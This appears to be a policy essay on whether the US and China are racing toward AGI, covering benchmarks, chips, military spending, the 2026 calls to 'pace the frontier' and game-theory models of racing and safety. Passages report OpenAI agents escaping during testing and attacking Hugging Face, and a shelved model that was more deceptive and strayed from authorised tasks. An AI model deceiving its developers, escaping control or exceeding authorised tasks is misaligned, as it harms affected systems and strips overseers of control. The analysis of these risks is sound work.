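Qi Ruifeng thinks the new test is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long, difficult work on its own. Hidden questions also make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in September 2025, when it ran DeepSeek's models and several American ones through 19 tests. The American lead was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the department that administers the chip controls,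 but Artificial Analysis independently reached a compatible result.

The units also affect how large the gap looks. In percentage terms, the 18-point gap at Artificial Analysis is about 28%, far more than the 3% in China Daily. A test on which the leading models all score close to the maximum will show a small gap, however different the models are at harder work. A gap in points also represents less time when the leaders are improving faster, so a lead can grow in points and stay the same in months. If the leaders gain two points a month, a follower 18 points behind is nine months behind, but at six points a month it is only three months behind.

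Comparisons also depend on which models they include. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, of how far China's open-weight models trail the American frontier. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. If American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, the true gap is larger than any of these figures.

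Chinese models used to be clearly cheaper, but that advantage has also weakened. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08.

The evidence suggests that Chinese models came close to American ones on established tests by the middle of 2026, but are now clearly behind on difficult independent work. Qi Ruifeng suspects that the gap could keep growing because AI now helps build its successors. Huxiu cites figures consistent with this, with Claude leading 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, up from less than 1%.

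### Compute and money

The gap in compute is larger than the gap in models. According to an estimate in Huxiu, a leading American developer has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. The estimate compares one of the best-equipped American companies with a relatively small Chinese one, so it exaggerates the difference between the countries.

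In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had recorded, and China about 15%. But its records covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and owners in China may well be less open about their clusters. Epoch also counted clusters by location, so one in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would not have counted as Chinese, although it helps to train Chinese models. The gap is widest on a third measure, the production of new chips. The forecast that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, but this leaves out the foreign chips that China already owns, rents or smuggles.

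Spending is just as hard to compare. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, about twelve to one. These figures cover money that investors put into companies. They leave out most Chinese state funding and what large firms such as Alibaba and Microsoft spend on their own data centres, so a fuller count would raise both countries' totals. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer.

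China has built models within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the compute. Efficient engineering explains some of this, and distillation may explain more. Neither the number of chips a country has nor the amount it spends can therefore substitute for a measure of its AI capability.

### Military AI

There is less public evidence on military programmes, and it is older. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year, well above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but Wallace applied the threshold to a country's whole defence budget, and a small new programme can easily grow that fast. The figures also depend on what counts as AI. Scharre used an estimate of $5 billion for 2020, which must have included much more.

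The US government says it created some programmes because of China. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years, which it said would counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for work on military uses of their frontier models.

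"Intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, has been an official aim of China's armed forces since 2019. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and estimated in 2021 that China was spending at least $1.6 billion a year, about what the Pentagon requested for 2024. Their records did not include classified purchases. Alexandr Wang, whose firm held Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States.

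It is also unclear how closely China's leading AI companies work with its armed forces. Triolo describes the developers of the most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. But Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military units had asked suppliers for systems that use DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that uses them. Both accounts could be true, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and the armed forces can use them without the company's help.

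The United States and China are each developing military AI with the other in mind. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether either is developing it faster than it would against a different opponent, or whether frontier models have yet made much difference to what their forces can do.

### The verdict on each test

**A shared goal.** The two governments share goals for chips and for worldwide use of their own technology, but it isn't clear that they share the goal of building AGI. The leading companies do share it, since those in both countries say they are trying to build it. The main weakness in the evidence is that China's leaders decide such matters in private, so a change of policy might not appear in a published plan until long afterwards.

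**Reaction.** Both countries pass this test. The sequence of chip rules and mineral bans leaves little doubt that each is responding to the other, and some responses came within a day. It is harder to show that particular models provoke particular policies. Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that Trump was right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had cancelled the order the day R1 came out.

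**Extra speed.** This test has the least evidence. China's chip industry shows signs of acceleration. The state's main semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, an increase of 47% before the American controls and 69% after them. That is consistent with a reaction to the controls, but three funding rounds are too few to prove it, and China wanted its own chips long before 2022.

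There is even less reason to think that China makes American companies build models faster. The top ten models in Artificial Analysis's ranking all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading model scores 65 and the best models from the other two companies score 62, while the best Chinese models score 47. Each of the three companies has two American rivals within three points, so the fear of losing customers to a better model would probably keep it in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. In China, the controls have almost certainly slowed model development, whatever the companies there want.

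There is some evidence that the United States is sacrificing other goals to compete with China on AI. The Action Plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, and campaigners against state AI laws regularly bring up China. Lawfare quotes advertisements for a federal moratorium on these laws that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". But many of these campaigners disliked the laws anyway, so this is weak evidence of a sacrifice. And when the United States approved H200 sales to China, it gave up some of its lead in compute for revenue and market share, which is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI.

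China has made a different sacrifice because of the rivalry. It passed up better American chips, and so accepted weaker models for a time, to build an industry that the United States can't cut off. That choice slows China's progress towards AGI. Evidence about chips and budgets doesn't show whether Chinese developers also give up safety to keep pace.

The United States and China are therefore already racing on chips, where both governments react to each other and China at least appears to be speeding up. On frontier models, the evidence better supports a race among companies, and the closest competitors are currently all American. As for a race between the two governments to reach AGI or superintelligence, there are American declarations and Chinese corporate ambitions, but so far no good evidence that the Chinese government is taking part.

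## Whether the race would go on whatever governments choose

People who call the AI race unstoppable may mean that somebody will keep building more capable AI, that AI will keep improving at its present speed, or that no government or company could change that speed. There is good evidence that somebody will keep building. But the speed depends on decisions by a fairly small number of companies and governments, and in 2026 a few of them slowed progress, at least briefly.

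The argument for staying ahead depends on the claim that nobody can change the speed of AI development. Its supporters often defend this claim with evidence that somebody will keep building AI, which is much easier to show. But if AI is coming anyway and governments can affect when it arrives, they still have a choice to make about safety.

### The case for inevitability

The number of capable companies is the simplest reason to expect AI development to continue. Three American companies are almost level at the frontier, and several Chinese ones are some months behind. If any one of them closed, the others would carry on. Open-weight models make the technology even harder to contain, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Researchers also publish many of their methods, so a newcomer doesn't have to rediscover them.

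A government that slowed AI might also hurt its own voters' savings. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and called data centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

Anthropic's record shows how strong the pressure is. In 2023 the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics later held this against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the 2023 promise in an August 2026 letter calling on AI companies to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the letter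 in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

A month before that decision, Amodei had argued that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this with his later call for a slowdown. If a company founded on caution would not promise to stop alone, its competitors probably wouldn't either. But a company that refuses to slow down alone may be willing to if its rivals have to as well.

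Gordon Goldstein, in a Council on Foreign Relations essay on Anthropic's warnings, argues that even a joint slowdown would be very hard to achieve, though he thinks the attempt may be necessary. He draws on a June 2026 Anthropic report, which concluded that a meaningful pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Goldstein adds that China is unlikely to take part, and that a global pause can't be achieved without it. These are serious obstacles to a worldwide pause, but they don't show that Washington couldn't slow American companies.

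### Decisions that changed the pace

The US government has already delayed frontier models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

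The order to Anthropic covered only access to finished models, not training, so the company could keep working on their successors. The order is good evidence that a government can change the pace of releases, but weaker evidence that it can change the pace of research.

OpenAI's decisions affect research more directly. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model was also reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

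A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, and in early December OpenAI was still within three points of the leader on Artificial Analysis's ranking. One company can evidently hold back a model for a month or so and keep its place. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them and a second escape would have been very damaging. Nobody has tested whether a leading company could wait a year without losing its place.

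The best evidence that a government can change the speed of AI development is that US chip controls have almost certainly slowed Chinese models. Many supporters of staying ahead defend the controls for that reason, so they already accept that governments can affect how fast AI advances. They doubt that Washington could slow its own companies without giving China the lead, which is a different objection from saying that governments can't slow AI.

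### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

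The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. According to a first-day count quoted by thezvi, 546 signers worked at Anthropic (9.8% of its workforce), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google or its AI company, Google DeepMind (1.9%). These shares are small, though senior researchers were heavily represented, and a petition can't show what the people who didn't sign think.

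IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning behind the letter and found some support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028, while METR projected in a simple forecast that AI would do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP was much less certain how much automation would speed up progress, or how dangerous the speedup would be.

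It also called "pacing" too vague to be a policy and proposed a definition. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. On this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Ball likewise has in mind a temporary slowdown to a speed "still much faster than even today's rate". Most supporters of pacing therefore agree that AI development will go on, but want to avoid a sudden acceleration.

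Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too mild. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to machines that replace humanity. The vagueness probably helped the organisers collect signatures, but it also means the signers might disagree about when to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

The debate became much louder in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of work on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, reproduces the post, which had 172 million views. Four days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which sets out three steps:

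1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

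Anthropic committed to the first step, giving evaluators access, without waiting for anyone else, but that step doesn't slow development. The second step would, and Anthropic can't take it alone. Governments would have to help because agreements between competitors to limit output may break antitrust law.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter first called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

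By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China.

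In ten months, Amodei went from calling a slowdown impossible to drafting legal limits on the pace of AI development. Both reasons he gave in September for slowing down concerned the danger of AI, not any new reason to trust autocracies. This suggests that at least some claims that the race is inevitable are really judgements that slowing down would do more harm than good, and such judgements can change.

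### Who agreed and who refused

Several of Amodei's competitors supported him within days. Altman said pacing would be "well worth" its cost and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). He had already called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and he said OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*).

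Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He had earlier suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, since they understand the technology and have a reason to keep one another honest. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction and had proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving control with a few companies.

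Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join a coordinated slowdown, even though his chief scientist had signed the July letter. He argued that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. That argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but less convincing for a disaster whose costs exceed everything the company owns.

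Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the most prominent opponent. On 6 September he announced on X that AGI had arrived and promised 400,000 more chips. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In August Huang had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

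On 15 September Huang and Amodei appeared separately at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Amodei compared AI companies to carmakers, who ought to check their own brakes when a competitor's fail. Huang told the same audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don't need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). According to a Korean account of the event, he regards safety as an engineering problem and thinks a company with good enough testing facilities can manage the risks and can decline to release a product it hasn't shown to be safe (정, 2026, *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*).

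The Hugging Face incident counts against part of it, because those agents escaped during testing, and one of the models behind them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, as Nolan reports. Huang also suggested in an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) that some companies want regulations "to their advantage". The worry is fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could afford to comply with new rules more easily than smaller firms. Huang has a financial interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips when the labs build faster.

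Huang and Zuckerberg both say that a company can set its own pace and that nobody needs to coordinate it. Neither claims that slowing down is impossible, but their opposition to coordination makes a voluntary agreement harder. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer stays out. They also note that the companies haven't agreed on whether to limit models' capabilities, the compute used for research, or something else.

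The US government could settle much of this by law, but Trump has shown little interest in doing so. Some people think he could use antitrust rules to stop the companies from coordinating. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### American rivals or China?

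Axios described the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Made-up payoffs for one company show how it works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 4 | 1 |

The company earns one point more by going fast, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both go fast and each get 1 when they could each have had 3. A law that made both slow down would leave both better off.

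The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, denies that the labs are in this position, because the danger is now too great. To add this danger to the example, suppose that each company that goes fast also imposes an expected loss, d, on both companies, because its models might cause a disaster. A company that goes fast then gains 1 and loses d. If d is 0.5, it still goes fast. If d is 2, it does better to slow down even when its rival goes fast, because its payoff is −2 if it slows down and −3 if it doesn't.

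Irving acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. He adds that once one lab stops, others can stop more easily. But the companies disagree about the danger. An executive who shares Huang's estimate will go fast, and an agreement is most useful when some participants think that way.

The same table could describe two countries, except that no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China, as the US government can on all American companies. It therefore matters whether rivalry between companies or between countries is driving the speed of AI development.

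Nobody has measured what drives the race, but most of the evidence points to competition among American companies, since the three leading companies' closest rivals are all American. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, says that the American labs feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with each other and "to a lesser extent" with China. He wants to solve the American problem first, through an industry consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. The consortium would share safety practices, fund outside testing and enforce coordinated delays.

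Some of the speed of AI development doesn't come from rivalry. Investors would want returns even from a monopoly, and AI research has become easier now that AI does much of the work. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

China's influence on the pace of American AI development is mostly indirect. Fear of China gives politicians a reason to oppose safety rules and support building data centres, so American companies may move faster because of China even when they aren't watching Chinese labs. Direct pressure would grow if American companies slowed down for long, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up and become their closest competitors. Washington could probably slow American development on its own for a time, though its lead would shrink. A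 long slowdown would need China's cooperation or a way to hold China back.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous in itself, partly because it can help start one. Suppose officials in one country wrongly believe that a rival is racing. They spend more and relax safety rules to avoid losing. The rival notices, concludes that it is in a race, and speeds up. Its reaction then seems to prove the officials right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely.

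The history of chip controls partly fits this account. Fear of losing a race to AGI helped persuade Biden's advisers to restrict China's chip supply, and the restrictions gave China a stronger reason to build its own chips. But China was responding to losing its supplies, which it would have resented even if no American had mentioned a race.

AGI is a better test of the argument because the talk came long before any Chinese effort to race. American executives and officials have spoken of a race with China since at least 2017, and the White House made the race official policy in 2025. If talk were enough to start a race, the Chinese government should by now be trying to reach AGI first. There is still no good evidence that it is, though a government could hide such a programme, and a reaction could take longer than nine years.

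Talk of a race has had a clearer effect inside the United States, where campaigners regularly cite China when arguing against AI laws. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore holds up as a warning that such talk is one of several causes of a race. It matters most when it persuades a government to do something its rival can't ignore, such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

The belief that nobody will slow down can be self-fulfilling in much the same way. A lab that expects its competitors to refuse has little reason to propose a joint slowdown, and when it proposes nothing, its competitors expect that it would refuse too. The July letter weakened that belief among the American companies by showing that senior people at several of them wanted the option to slow down, but no comparable group of Chinese developers signed it.

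## How racing lowers safety

In some contests, each side goes fast because it believes its rivals won't slow down, while in others it would go fast even if it were certain that they would. Economists and political scientists tell the two apart with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also use it to work out when competition makes developers less careful.

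### Two kinds of contest

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce either kind. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The one that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger of a catastrophe.

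Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If both countries are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus c. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first in each cell:

| c = 1 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

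This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that Axios saw among the AI companies. Both countries accelerate and get 5 instead of 6.

If the danger is greater and c is 3, the payoffs change:

| c = 3 | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each country now does better by being careful if the other is careful (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), and by accelerating if the other accelerates (3 rather than 1). Mutual restraint is stable as long as each side expects it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, restraint breaks down even if each country is sure the other will hold back.

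A country in a stag hunt doesn't need complete trust in its rival. With c at 3, it should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than two-thirds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that much less trust is enough. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each side, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the order is clear from the text.) On those figures, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

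The argument for valuing mutual restraint so highly starts from an assumption that supporters of a race already make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

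Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might build superintelligence anyway. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It will build the system, though it would have no reason to if it were sure that China would hold back.

### Which one describes AI?

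Whether one side does better by holding back when its rival does depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, works out the threshold. Let W be the benefit of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the loss from a disaster, and p the chance of one. If the rival holds back, building the AI is worth (1 − p)W − pD on average and not building it is worth 0, so holding back is better when p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the loss and the benefit are equally large.

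The harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in that formula. A government that dreads a Chinese victory can still be in a stag hunt, but it will need more confidence that China will hold back before it does so itself. Two papers with more elaborate models, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint serve each state's own interest.

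*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper leaves the danger of disaster out of this calculation on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a more distant one. The omission makes little difference for a leader who agrees with Jensen Huang that the danger is close to zero.

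The two governments may also disagree about the value of c. If Washington believes c is 1 and Beijing believes it is 3, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does. Beijing will expect this and accelerate too. Restraint therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree on c.

Restraint is also harder to sustain when people think AGI is close. In another version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and until then each country earns something from the AI it already has. Even with c at 1, both countries can stay careful if each earns enough more by doing so than it would by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one choice, the difference must exceed about 0.11 per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 when the chance is 50%.

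### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. He thought its severity depended on two conditions. The first is whether defence has the advantage over attack, because a state that can protect itself easily has less to fear from a neighbour's weapons. The second is whether other states can tell defensive moves from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming them. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and defensive and offensive moves look the same.

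AI does badly on the second condition because its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers, and during the Hugging Face clean-up even leading American models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. American chip controls raise the same problem, since the US government regards them as protection while the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

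It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Defenders who get a new model first can use it to fix flaws in their systems before anyone exploits them. But an AI that could disable a country's nuclear forces before they could retaliate would greatly favour attack, and people who argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage assume it could do this.

### How much safety a lead can buy

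*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses any level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

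A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so the follower has as much to fear from it as the leader does.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower has two options:

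- It can concede. The leader's AI then works with probability s, which gives the follower s(1 − e) on average.
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so the follower gets about s − Δ.

The follower concedes if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

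With enmity of 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.5 without being overtaken, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If it tried for 0.6, the follower would get a payoff of 0.24 by conceding and 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. Halving the lead to 0.15 reduces safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. If enmity is 0.3 instead, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety.

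This result gives some support both to advocates of export controls, because a bigger lead allows more care, and to advocates of diplomacy, because less enmity does the same. Neither group can use the formula to calculate how safe a 12-month lead would be, because Δ is measured in safety given up, not in time.

The result also depends on which rival is closest, and the leading American companies' closest rivals are one another. Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.3 with enmity of 0.6, and leads another American company by only 0.05 with enmity of 0.2. Its lead over the Chinese company would allow safety of 0.5, but its lead over the American one allows only 0.25, so a larger national lead over China wouldn't make it more careful.

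Adding competitors also usually increases the danger. If enmity is 1, teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and all teams know one another's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

### Is it safer to know how the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

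| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winning AI is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams cut safety whenever they are close, even if both are strong. But in the second row, where enmity is lower and precautions slow a team down more relative to the advantage it gets from skill, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private.

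Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the state with the higher score doesn't always win, and a number m sets how much the score counts. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1 and 65% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the safety level becomes Δ/e again. In the case they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They expect m to rise as researchers learn what works, so openness might help early in a race and do harm near the end.

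They also considered races in which both the winner and the loser run dangerous tests. Each state then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this is the more realistic case for AI, since those agents escaped during testing, which can happen whether or not a company wins the race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take a more favourable view of openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing isn't stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable,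 as in a stag hunt, so a race can continue even when a firm would lose very little by slowing down. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, about 1.5% less.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models for a time before release. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, and in the middle range of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint unworkable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries. Both countries benefit from mutual restraint, but only while each would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

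The models' conclusions differ because competitors can do different things with what they learn about each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms keep watching each other and can threaten to race again if one cheats. Publishing capabilities may therefore be risky without an agreement, but necessary once rivals have one.

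### When the follower is the problem

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that it can also be safer. In its model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and each can deploy it early or wait until it is safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is very weak, the trailing state doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. But a capable trailing state that fears its rival's victory will risk deploying an unsafe version, and the danger to both states falls if it catches up.

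If the model is right, a modest American lead could be more dangerous than a huge lead or none when hostility is high. China is arguably a capable follower, but nobody has measured hostility on the model's scale.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns safety researchers that when a technology becomes safer, a state may respond by deploying a more powerful and riskier version, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. This can cancel some or all of the safety improvement. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, the leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

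### A race in speed

Developers can also reduce safety by leaving less time for it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, a slower lab gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But a lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning and counts only a third of the danger it adds, because a disaster would hit all three labs.

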